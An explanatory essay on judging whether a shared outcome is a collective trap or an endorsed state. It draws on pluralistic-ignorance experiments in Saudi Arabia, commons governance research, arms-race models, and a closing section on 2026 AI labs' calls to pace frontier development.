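Members of a group will rarely all give the same answer. In the TikTok sample, 60 percent of users preferred a joint shutdown and 40 percent did not, so shutting down the accounts without compensation would not have been a Pareto improvement. But since the average user would pay $24 for the shutdown, those who wanted it valued it more in total than the others valued keeping TikTok. They could in principle have compensated the others and still been better off. The present state is therefore a trap for the whole group only if such payments are feasible. Otherwise, it is a trap for some members and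 an endorsed state for others.

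## Checking whether public behaviour matches private opinion

People can also be stuck because they are wrong about what others want. Suppose custom on the lake keeps women off the boats. Nine of the ten fishers would like to take a daughter aboard, which would be worth 2 a season to each of them, but each would lose 0.5 for every neighbour who disapproved. Only the tenth fisher disapproves, so each of the nine would gain 1.5 overall. But each of them believes that six neighbours disapprove, expects to lose 3 and gain 2, and leaves the daughter ashore. Because nobody breaks the custom, they never learn that only one neighbour disapproves.

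A system watching the boats would see ten fishers keeping the custom. If it knew that only one of them disapproved, and assumed that the others knew this too, it would infer that taking a daughter aboard was worth less than 0.5 to them.

Most people in a group can privately hold an opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and so act against their own view. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) calls this pluralistic ignorance. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. The economist Timur Kuran uses a related term, preference falsification, for misstating one's preference in public because of what others will accept.

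Pluralistic ignorance makes a practice look endorsed because people comply with it. With preference falsification, people also praise the practice, so a system that relies on their public statements will be misled too. Each can reinforce the other, since a fisher who praises the custom to avoid trouble gives the neighbours another reason to think it is popular. But people can also falsify their preferences while knowing what others really think. If the authorities punish dissent, everyone may know that everyone else is lying, and correcting beliefs will not remove the punishment.

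### What Saudi husbands thought of one another

In October 2017, Bursztyn and his co-authors brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed what share of the others in his group agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 percent.

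The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Of the men who saw no figure, 23.5 percent signed their wives up, compared with 32 percent of those who saw it. The information made no clear difference among men who had guessed too high, but sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent among the rest. We would expect this if false beliefs had been holding men back, although the difference in effect between these two groups could be due to chance.

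Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three quarters of the men by phone:

| Husbands' reports | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 44% | 57% |

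The difference in employment could easily be chance. The other differences are clearer, but they rest on what husbands said.

The information may also have changed some men's own opinions, which the researchers did not measure again. But the effect was about the same among men who had supported women's work from the start, so persuasion is unlikely to explain most of it.

This first experiment measured what husbands wanted, but a custom that husbands endorse could still be a trap for their wives. In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and doing so in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Some first learned that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to about 33 percent, and more of them also turned up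 for the work.

### How often people misjudge one another

The Saudi result is part of a wider pattern. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 60 countries and found that most people in every one supported women's freedom to work outside the home. Support averaged 91 percent, but people underestimated it by about 21 points. They underestimated men's support by 29 points and women's by 13. *Swaying Gender Norms Around Women's Work in Indonesia* (Cameron, Contreras Suarez and Setyonaluri, 2023) found similar mistakes among more than 4,000 Indonesians, who also underestimated how many men supported sharing childcare.

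Part of the gap may come from the way people guess. Someone who has no idea might guess about 50 percent, which is too low when the true figure is 91. The 60-country survey also covered support for giving women priority for leadership jobs. People underestimated support in India, where 93.5 percent were in favour, and overestimated it in the Czech Republic, where 28 percent were. The researchers think people give minority views too much weight, but uncertainty alone would produce much the same pattern.

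*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) covers nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Some 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent of their fellow citizens would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. A tendency to guess close to 50 percent would not explain the overall result, because the average guess was below 50 percent while the true figure was above it.

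People who thought others were willing were also more willing themselves. Each extra point in someone's guess went with a 0.46-point rise in that person's own chance of being willing. If the guesses cause the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But the survey did not test this by correcting anyone's beliefs, and willingness may instead cause the guesses, because people tend to assume that others think as they do.

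Such mistakes are common but not universal. Bangladesh was one of the 60 countries with majority support for women's freedom to work. But in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026) asked couples in 903 rural households about the wife's own work. Only 45 percent of women and 41 percent of men approved of her working outside the home, and 21 percent of women and 17 percent of men approved of her selling fish in a local market. People in the majority guessed their neighbours' views quite accurately, while those in the minority thought their own view was more popular than it was. Correcting beliefs here would mostly show supporters of women's work that fewer people agree with them than they thought.

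The custom in these villages is therefore closer to an endorsed state than the Saudi one, though many women there still disagree with it. The two surveys also used different questions, and people can support a freedom for women in general without wanting their own wife to use it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the Saudi result with the original questions but found markedly different patterns with questions about how women's work affects the family. Opinions can also change quickly. In a larger survey of the same part of Bangladesh, 52 percent of women in 2021 approved of women working full-time in fish farming, but by 2023 the figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

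How often people talk about a subject may be an early clue. In a later survey of Saudi men, those who very rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives underestimated support for it by 40 points on average, and those who discussed it very often by only 4. But the men who thought others disapproved may have avoided the subject for that reason.

### How much a correction changes

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people. Only a fifth of the beliefs it analysed were reasonably close to the truth for more than half of respondents. Most errors were heavily concentrated on one side of the truth. Journals may favour papers that find mistakes, so the true error rate could be lower.

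Giving people accurate information usually moved their beliefs in the right direction, and in about 40 percent of studies it moved them at least halfway to the truth. Behaviour was harder to change. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang used a "persuasion rate", which is roughly the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who would not otherwise have acted. If everyone in the treated group gets the information and nobody in the control group does, it is

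(share acting when told − share acting when not told) / (1 − share acting when not told)

The rate is (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11 percent, for the Saudi sign-ups and about 2 percent for wives' employment months later. About a third of the studies in the review had rates above 10 percent, and the great majority of those measured behaviour immediately. If a test measures behaviour only on the same day, we may therefore mistake a brief reaction for an escape from a trap.

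### Getting honest answers to sensitive questions

These comparisons all assume that people report their own views truthfully. Bursztyn and Yang warn that where stigma is strong, people's answers about others may be more accurate than their answers about themselves. If 87 percent of the men in Riyadh said they supported women working but only 63 percent really did, then their average guess about other men's support was right and there was no pluralistic ignorance to correct.

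An anonymous survey is the simplest protection against dishonest answers. In Riyadh, local staff had the men's names but never saw their answers, while the researchers saw the answers with only the last three digits of each phone number. But this works only if people believe their answers are anonymous. Any remaining dishonesty could push the result either way, since some men may have wanted to look modern to the researchers and others may have feared their neighbours.

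A list experiment makes it harder to tell what any one person thinks. In a national survey of about 1,500 Saudi men, Bursztyn and colleagues showed one group three statements about matters such as the minimum wage and asked only how many they agreed with. A second group saw the same three plus the statement about women's work. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agreed with the extra statement. The estimate was 80 percent, against 82 percent when the researchers asked directly, which is good evidence that most men meant what they said.

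The method doesn't hide everyone's answer, because a man who agrees with none of the four statements has to answer "zero", which reveals that he opposes women working. It also assumes that adding a statement doesn't change how people answer the others. Its estimates are less precise than those from direct questions. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 0.8, two groups of 730 give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, while asking 730 people directly gives about 3. Finally, the method estimates support only for a whole group, so it can't show whether the people who privately support a change are the ones who underestimate others' support.

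Another method, randomised response, uses chance to hide each person's opinion. In one version, everyone tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 70 percent say "yes", the coin accounts for 50 points, and the other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so true support is 40 percent. People who distrust the method can distort the result. If a tenth of those who toss heads refuse to say "yes", the total falls to 65 percent and the estimate to 30 percent.

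For the 60-country survey, Bursztyn and colleagues tried randomised response on the question about leadership jobs with about 1,000 Americans. Support was 35 percent with one method and 32 percent with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interviewer's gender hardly affected answers, and people gave nearly the same guess whether asked how many others "will say" they agree or "will truly agree". Still, measured American support for women's freedom to work was 100 percent, so that question may be too easy to agree with.

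### Would they pay for it?

People may honestly say they favour climate action or women's employment but be unwilling to give anything up for it. In Riyadh, 87 percent supported women's work, but 68 percent of men who knew the true figure still took a $5 gift card instead of signing their wives up.

This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. The men had agreed that women should be *allowed* to work, which didn't commit them to finding work for their own wives, and some wives may not have wanted jobs. The men's stated opinions did predict their choices. Among those who saw no figure, about 11 percent of opponents signed up, compared with an inferred 25 percent or so of supporters.

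The climate researchers also compared people's answers with their donations. In a sample of about 2,000 Americans, those who said they would give 1 percent of their income donated 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. The answers therefore help predict donations, but the two groups differed much less than "yes" and "no" suggest, because many people who said "no" also gave. The 69 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of people worldwide who would actually pay a 1 percent climate levy.

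To help judge whether a state is a trap, a test of private opinion should ask people to give up as much as the alternative would really require of them. A fisher's willingness to give up a $5 gift card to support women on the boats is very little evidence that he would accept a season of his neighbours' disapproval.

### Running the test

A full test starts by measuring private opinions and guesses about others separately, with a list experiment or similar check on a random part of the sample. The researchers then tell a random half the true level of support. Afterwards, they measure a costly action, both immediately and some months later, and ask again for people's own opinions, to separate those who feel freer to act from those who have changed their minds. We can read the results as follows:

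| Private opinion | Guesses about others | Behaviour after correction | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most oppose the practice | Most think others favour it | Changes | Trap held in place at least partly by false beliefs |
| Most oppose it | Most think others favour it | Stays the same | Incentives, habit, insincere answers or a weak test |
| Most oppose it | Accurate | Nothing to correct | Possibly another kind of trap |
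| Most favour it | Accurate | Nothing to correct | Probably endorsed by those asked |

The second row needs the most care. Suppose the fishers on the original lake wrongly believe that their neighbours like it empty. Telling them the truth wouldn't change how they fish, because each would still get 2 more by fishing hard. They would still be in a trap, and the previous section's questions about a joint change would be a better way to find it.

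A correction can also fail because it reaches people one at a time. With the buyer's premium on offer, a fisher who learns privately that the other nine would all rather fish lightly has little reason to ease off unless all nine are likely to ease off too. The fishers may need to hear the news together, because even a convention that everyone dislikes can last until enough people expect it to end. If a private correction has no effect, a public one is worth trying before concluding that false beliefs are not the problem.

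## Judging depleted and well-kept commons

Fishers who have learned that they all want a fuller lake still need to agree on limits and enforce them. If they have no way to set limits, an empty lake is weak evidence of what they want. A full lake may depend on rules that a visitor would never notice.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides how many cattle to keep. The owner of an extra cow gets all the income from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. As on the lake, each person gains by taking more, so the herdsmen keep adding cattle until they ruin the pasture.

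Hardin acknowledged that a shared pasture might do well for centuries if war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and animals low. Its good condition would then not be evidence that the herdsmen wanted to protect it. If every commons worked this way, all the depleted ones would be traps, and the rest would be healthy only because they had few users.

Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, objects that this treats herdsmen like the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't make a deal because the police keep them apart. People who share a pasture can usually meet and change the rules. Whether they manage to is a question of fact and varies from place to place.

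Ostrom's research group screened more than 500 case studies to find those with comparable information. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take, and 11 had no organisation. Governments managed none of these fisheries. Farmers ran 25 of the 47 irrigation systems in the sample, and 18 of those performed well. This is strong evidence that users can govern a commons, but it doesn't show how often they do, because researchers may be more likely to write about communities with interesting institutions.

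The group also looked for rules that successful communities had in common, and found too much variety. There were 27 different kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about how much they could take, or when and where. Ostrom therefore looked for broader regularities, which she called design principles. In their updated form, they are:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
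- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also pay more.
- Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to them, and they check both the resource and how much people take.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises their right to make rules.
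- Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work of governing it.

Ostrom reports that Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás later examined over 100 studies that had tested these principles. Two thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems followed most of the principles and failed systems did not. Some of the studies that did not confirm this used a very rigid interpretation of the principles.

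Whether people enforce rules matters more than whether the rules exist on paper. Ostrom describes a comparison of 163 forests, in which the 76 that governments had legally protected were no denser than the other 87. But among 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more tended to have denser forests. Causation could run both ways, since people may monitor a forest more if it is worth guarding.

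A healthy resource can also have more than one explanation. In a study of 152 forests, Chhatre and Agrawal found that the forests most likely to regenerate had strong local enforcement, but also low commercial value and few people who depended on them for a living. Someone who saw only the trees could not tell how much of the forest's health was due to protection rather than low demand.

### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

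Field studies can't easily separate the effects of talking, monitoring and punishment, because successful communities tend to have all three. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated communication from punishment in a series of experiments. Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared one, where each person's return fell as the group invested more.

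The group would do best by investing 36 tokens in the shared market, but in the Nash equilibrium each of the eight people invests 8, for a total of 64. Compared with using only the fixed market, someone who invests x tokens when the group invests X in total gains an amount proportional to x(72 − X). When the other seven invest 8 each, this becomes x(16 − x), which is largest at x = 8. The group's total gain is proportional to X(72 − X), which is 1,296 at 36 tokens but only 512 at 64, so in equilibrium the group gets about 40 percent of its maximum gain.

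People who couldn't communicate did even worse than this at first, because they invested more than 64 tokens. The experiments then added different tools:

- *Talking.* After ten rounds, participants could discuss what to do before making their decisions in private. Nothing enforced their promises and some people broke them, but repeated discussion raised the group's earnings substantially.
- *Fining.* Participants could pay a fee to fine someone else. This reduced overuse, but they fined one another so much that the costs outweighed the benefits. A few seem to have fined cooperative members in revenge.
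- *Talking and choosing whether to have fines.* Groups that decided to adopt their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the optimum, even after subtracting the fines. This was the best result in any of the experiments.

The groups that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines may not fully explain their success. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that the power to punish did not raise yields, whether or not people could make informal agreements. The agreements worked much better. Yet all the self-organised systems in Ostrom's field studies used monitoring and penalties. Fines may matter more over decades than in an afternoon's experiment because people have more time to be tempted. A lack of communication is therefore a stronger warning sign in a commons than a lack of fines.

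Experiments with people other than students have found similar results. Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Within and Between Group Variation of Individual Strategies in Common Pool Resources*, found that communication helped members of Colombian fishing communities coordinate their harvests. Ostrom describes another Colombian experiment, in which villagers harvested from an imaginary forest. People from five villages could talk to each other, while people from five others faced an official limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Those under the limit took more, even though it was set at the best level for the group. Rules imposed by outsiders may therefore fail even where users would have welcomed the result.

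### Choosing the rules

In most such experiments, participants have to accept the researchers' rules. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports an experiment, published by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in 2006, that let participants choose. In each of 30 rounds, each of the 84 participants joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not.

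Everyone then received 20 units of money and decided how much to contribute to a project that benefited all members of their group equally. Each person would earn 52 in a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished anyone, but only 40 if nobody contributed. An individual always earned more by keeping the money. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else, or to give someone else 1.

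| | Group with sanctions | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people choosing it, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Share of people choosing it, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |

At first, the group with sanctions was poorer because of punishment. But from the fifth round on, people who contributed generously there earned more than people who contributed little or nothing in the other group, and participants gradually moved to the group with sanctions. As contributions rose, members had less reason to punish anyone.

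People's contributions depended heavily on which group they were in. Of those who moved to the group with sanctions, 27 percent went from contributing nothing in one round to contributing everything in the next. Their preferences are unlikely to have changed that quickly. A system that used only contribution data would have wrongly inferred that these people had suddenly gone from not caring about the project to caring a great deal.

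People's choice of group is better evidence of what they endorse because, like the fishers' vote on a binding rule, it is also a choice about how others will behave.

After only one round, though, we might have concluded that most people preferred a world without sanctions. In a further experiment, Gürerk told new participants how earlier groups had fared. The new participants were less reluctant to join a group with punishment and reached full cooperation sooner, so some of the initial reluctance probably came from not knowing how well the rules would work. Similarly, fishers who reject a limit they have never tried give weaker evidence of their preferences than fishers who abandon one after several seasons.

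Choosing a group also differs somewhat from choosing rules for everyone. Someone who stayed in the group without sanctions in the first round may have wanted all 84 to move but seen no benefit in moving alone.

### Buying a way out

People sometimes buy protection for themselves instead of restoring a shared resource or paying for shared protection. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*. The 7,504 participants, nearly all of them students, played in groups of four, where two "rich" members started with 120 units of money and two "poor" members with 80.

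In each of ten rounds, each person could put up to 20 units towards a private solution costing 60, which protected only the buyer, or a public one costing 160, which protected all four group members. Anyone without protection at the end lost all their remaining money. A group that paid only for the public solution would have 240 units left in total, while a group whose members all bought only private protection would have 160.

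If all four shared the public cost equally, each would pay 40 instead of the 60 that private protection costs, so rich and poor would both be better off. But if the other three buy private protection, the fourth can't afford the public solution alone and has to buy private protection too. Everyone buying private protection is therefore a collective trap. This is closer to a coordination game than to the original lake, because once the other three have paid 40 each, the fourth would also rather pay 40 than 60.

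Real groups did much worse than either benchmark and ended with about 86 units on average. About 62 percent of rich members bought private protection, compared with 32 percent of poor ones, and the rich did so more often in all 34 countries. It made no difference whether they had become rich by luck or by doing well at a task. Poor members ended up unprotected more than twice as often as rich ones, and inequality rose in every country.

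About 61 percent of groups paid for the public solution, but in four fifths of these at least one person had also bought private protection. This suggests that many people bought private protection because they weren't sure the others would pay for the public solution. Before the game, participants said on average that it would be fair for the rich to contribute 43 percent of their money to the public solution, but the rich contributed only 31 percent. Poor members contributed 40 percent, almost exactly what participants considered fair for them.

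Suppose a system finds a coast where every house has its own flood wall. The walls are good evidence that the owners want protection from floods and can afford it, but not that they prefer separate walls to a shared sea defence. They may have built separately because they expected their neighbours not to contribute to a shared one.

The experiment's rules made both kinds of protection equally good, so it doesn't show that real private solutions are usually traps. People may like private cars or schools for qualities that a public alternative can't match. If the rich had to pay more than 60 towards the public solution, they would prefer private protection, and the present state would no longer be a trap for the whole group.

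Here too, people's choices about rules are more informative than their individual actions. Malthouse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which groups could vote to stop their members from buying private solutions, and often did. If a coastal town bans private walls to fund a shared defence, that is much better evidence of what its residents want than if everyone builds their own wall.

### Questions to ask about a commons

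To judge a depleted commons, we should first find out who can use it. If anyone can, outsiders may take whatever the existing users leave, and restraint achieves little even if all the existing users agree to it. If access is restricted, we should ask who is left out. A village that keeps its fishery healthy by excluding the next village may endorse the result, but the excluded village may not.

Next, we should ask whether the users can talk to one another, monitor what each takes, punish overuse and make their own rules. This changes how much the depletion tells us. Suppose that, before seeing the lake, we think its users are equally likely to want it full or to endorse depleting it. Suppose also that users who want it full and have all these tools manage to restore it 70 percent of the time. If the lake is depleted anyway, the chance that they are in a trap is

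0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23 percent

If they have no such tools, the lake will be depleted whatever they want, and the chance stays at 50 percent. Depletion despite working tools is therefore weaker evidence of a trap than depletion without them. But depletion without tools doesn't establish a trap either, so we would need to ask the users about the alternative.

If the tools exist, the next step is to check whether anyone tried to use them. If users discussed a limit, understood it and voted it down, that is fairly good evidence that they prefer the present state to that limit. If they never discussed one, they may not know that it would work, or each may be waiting for someone else to organise a meeting. If they adopted a limit but failed to enforce it, that suggests they wanted a change but lacked the means.

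Finally, we should find out who blocked any attempt at change. If a government refused to recognise the users' rules or replaced them with its own, the depletion is stronger evidence about the government than about the users. The opposition may also have come from inside the group, perhaps from a fisher who could move to another lake. If that fisher would actually lose from the change, the depleted lake is a trap only for the others.

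The same questions help with a healthy commons. If the users pay monitors and fine one another to keep a lake full, they probably want it full, because they are giving up money and fish for it. If the lake is full because only two boats ever visit it, we learn very little about what the users want. If an outside authority keeps other boats away by force, the full lake is evidence of the authority's preferences.

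### What the fisheries figures can tell us

Tuna are a hard test for shared rules because they swim across national boundaries. Countries manage them through regional organisations, where governments can negotiate and set catch limits. *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) reports that the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) now classes just over 91 percent of assessed tuna stocks as biologically sustainable, a higher share than in its previous report. These stocks supply over 99 percent of the catch from assessed tuna stocks. The FAO credits the regional organisations' precautionary management.

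If a tuna stock recovers after governments agree on limits, the earlier overfishing was more likely a trap than a sign that the governments didn't value the fish, because they accepted smaller catches once others would do the same. The figures support this reading only moderately, since they combine many fisheries and don't compare each stock before and after a particular rule. They also reflect what governments agreed to, which may differ from what crews or coastal communities wanted. Wyke was writing for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries and so has an interest in showing that management works.

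The FAO's 2026 report classes 62.4 percent of marine stocks across all species as sustainable, leaving 37.6 percent overfished. The overfished share rose from 35.5 percent in the previous assessment, partly because of changes in method and newly added stocks. The report covers only about 70 percent of the world's fisheries, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026).

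All 15 monitored Antarctic stocks are sustainable, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Wyke reports that regions with fewer sustainable stocks tend to have heavier fishing and less capacity to manage it, so their depleted stocks are poor evidence that fishers there care less about the future. But weak management may partly reflect how much governments have chosen to spend on it, so we would also need to know whether fishers had asked for more.

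Some overfished stocks may not be worth the cost of protecting, so we shouldn't read the 37.6 percent as the share of fisheries in a trap. Manuel Barange of the FAO points out that smaller fisheries can have proportionally higher management costs and much lower returns. This may help explain why sustainable stocks make up 62.4 percent of all stocks but supply 72.6 percent of the catch. Users of a stock that costs too much to manage may endorse its depleted state, like the fishers with the expensive patrol.

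The figure can also miss traps. The FAO uses a biological test, which a stock passes, roughly, if it is large enough to produce its maximum sustainable catch. The stock in Conrad and Smith's open-access fishery settled at half its natural maximum, which in their model is exactly the level that produces the largest sustainable catch. It would pass the FAO's test even though the boats make no profit and would all earn more if they all fished less.

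## Judging arms races

An arsenal, like a depleted fishery, is ambiguous evidence of what people want. A state with 1,000 missiles may want them for conquest or prestige, or only to match a neighbour that also has 1,000. In the second case, both states might prefer to have none.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two peaceful states can end up in an arms race. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. One state builds missiles in case of attack, its neighbour feels threatened and builds some too, and the first state concludes that it was right to worry.

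Jervis described two ways of reading a rival's build-up in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). On the spiral reading, the rival is arming because it is afraid, so threats make things worse and concessions may calm it down. On the deterrence reading, the rival is arming because it wants something, so concessions encourage it and only firmness will stop it. Supporters of the spiral reading often cite Europe before 1914, while supporters of the deterrence reading cite Germany in the 1930s.

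The type of weapon states buy can help show whether they want an arms race or are trapped in one. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a frightened state can buy fortifications instead of tanks. But many weapons serve both purposes.

### Fear and desire in Richardson's model

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson put the two motives into one equation, which he set out in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). Let x be a state's arsenal and y its rival's. The state's arsenal then grows at the rate

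dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g

Here a is fear, or how strongly the state reacts to its rival's weapons. Restraint, m, reflects the cost and fatigue of keeping weapons, and g is the state's desire for them regardless of its rival.

Suppose two states are identical. Their arsenals stop growing when dx/dt is zero and x equals y, which gives

x = g / (m − a)

This works only if restraint is stronger than fear. Otherwise, the arsenals grow without limit.

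Two states with a = 0.8, m = 1 and g = 2 each end up with an arsenal of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. Two states with a = 0, m = 1 and g = 10 also end up with 10 each. The first pair are armed mostly out of fear and the second entirely because they want to be, but an observer who only counts weapons can't tell the pairs apart.

If the rival disarms and stays disarmed, y is zero and the state's arsenal settles at g/m, which is 2 for the fearful state and 10 for the other. We can therefore tell the motives apart by how a state responds to a change in its rival's arsenal, though not by the level of its own. A partial cut is enough. If the rival cuts its arsenal only to 5, the fearful state will settle at 6.

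The observer has to wait, though, because the fearful state disarms gradually. If time is measured in years, then one year after its rival disarms, the fearful state still has an arsenal of about 5, and after three years it has about 2.4.

A failed treaty is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the two states in each pair scrap all their arms and the treaty then lapses, both pairs eventually return to 10. But the fearful pair takes about three and a half years to get halfway back, while the other pair takes about eight months.

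Motives are harder to infer from real arsenals. Two arsenals may grow together because a new technology has made both states want more weapons, even if neither is reacting to the other. A state that wants to outrank its rival will also cut back when the rival does, so *a* may measure competitiveness instead of fear. A state waiting for a chance to attack might instead arm faster as its rival weakens.

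We also can't infer the nonstrategic term from the response. A government that benefits at elections from having a menacing enemy may match its rival's cuts and increases as any other government would, but still not want the rival to disarm. To find out whether two states are in a trap, we still need to know how they rank the outcomes.

### What each side thinks the other wants

The table gives three possible sets of payoffs for a state that can arm or hold back:

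| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Arm alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hold back alone | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Verdict on both arming | Trap | Trap | Endorsed |

In all three games, a state that expects its rival to arm does better by arming too. An agreement needs enforcement in the prisoner's dilemma, as on the original lake, but trust may be enough in the assurance game, as on the lake with the buyer's premium.

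The psychologist Scott Plous suspected that the nuclear arms race was neither a pure prisoner's dilemma nor a pure assurance game. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Plous asked United States senators to rate the four combinations of arming and disarming, first for their own country and then as they thought Soviet leaders would. The senators tended to rate mutual disarmament best for the United States, but thought Soviet leaders would most like to arm while the Americans disarmed. Soviet leaders' public statements suggested that they too preferred mutual disarmament, and thought the United States would most like to arm while the Soviet Union disarmed.

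Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. Each side has the preferences of the assurance game but believes that its rival would rather arm alone. Each therefore expects the rival to arm whatever happens, and arms in response. Both end up armed, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but partly because of a mistaken belief, much like the Saudi husbands' belief about their neighbours.

The evidence is much better for the American side than for the Soviet side. Senators answered a questionnaire, but the evidence on Soviet preferences comes from public statements, and a government that wanted to dominate would also say that it preferred peace. The senators may also have flattered their own country, or been right about Soviet leaders. A stronger test would privately ask decision-makers on both sides how they rank the outcomes and how they think their rival ranks them. If each side's real ranking is more peaceful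 than the other believes, the race is at least partly a perceptual dilemma.

### Reassurance that costs something

A state can try to show by its actions that it is peaceful when saying so proves little. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative rival. Such a state can make a concession that gives up too much for an untrustworthy state to want to imitate it, but not so much that it would be ruinous if the rival took advantage.

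Suppose a state with the assurance payoffs above thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. To keep things simple, assume that a trustworthy rival will hold back and an untrustworthy one will arm. If p is the chance of a trustworthy rival, holding back is better when

4p − 2(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

This requires p to be above 0.8, so the state arms. Now the rival destroys some of its missiles. If a trustworthy state would do this 90 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 percent, the chance that the rival is trustworthy rises to

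0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82 percent

The state can now hold back. A speech that both kinds of rival would make would have left the figure at 50 percent.

Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors checked the other. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would unilaterally cut 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A state planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so withdrawing them would have undermined its plans.

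The Soviet Union's economic trouble could also explain the cuts, since a state that can't afford its tanks may get rid of them whatever its intentions. This makes the cuts weaker evidence about motives, but they still made an attack harder. The treaty is also good evidence that both governments preferred joint cuts to the status quo, since either could have refused to sign.

### Do AI developers want to race?

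AI companies have competed for years to build more capable systems, and in 2026 many of their leaders said they would like to go more slowly. As Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. The leaders may regret being caught in a collective trap, or they may be saying what suits them.

The case that the AI race is a trap starts with the people working in it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but doesn't ask for an immediate pause. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common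 knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge would help most if the race is an assurance game.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan. The first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, has committed to it. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing commercial advantage, and would let the United States keep its lead.

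On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

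Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures on pretraining loss, a closely related measure, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

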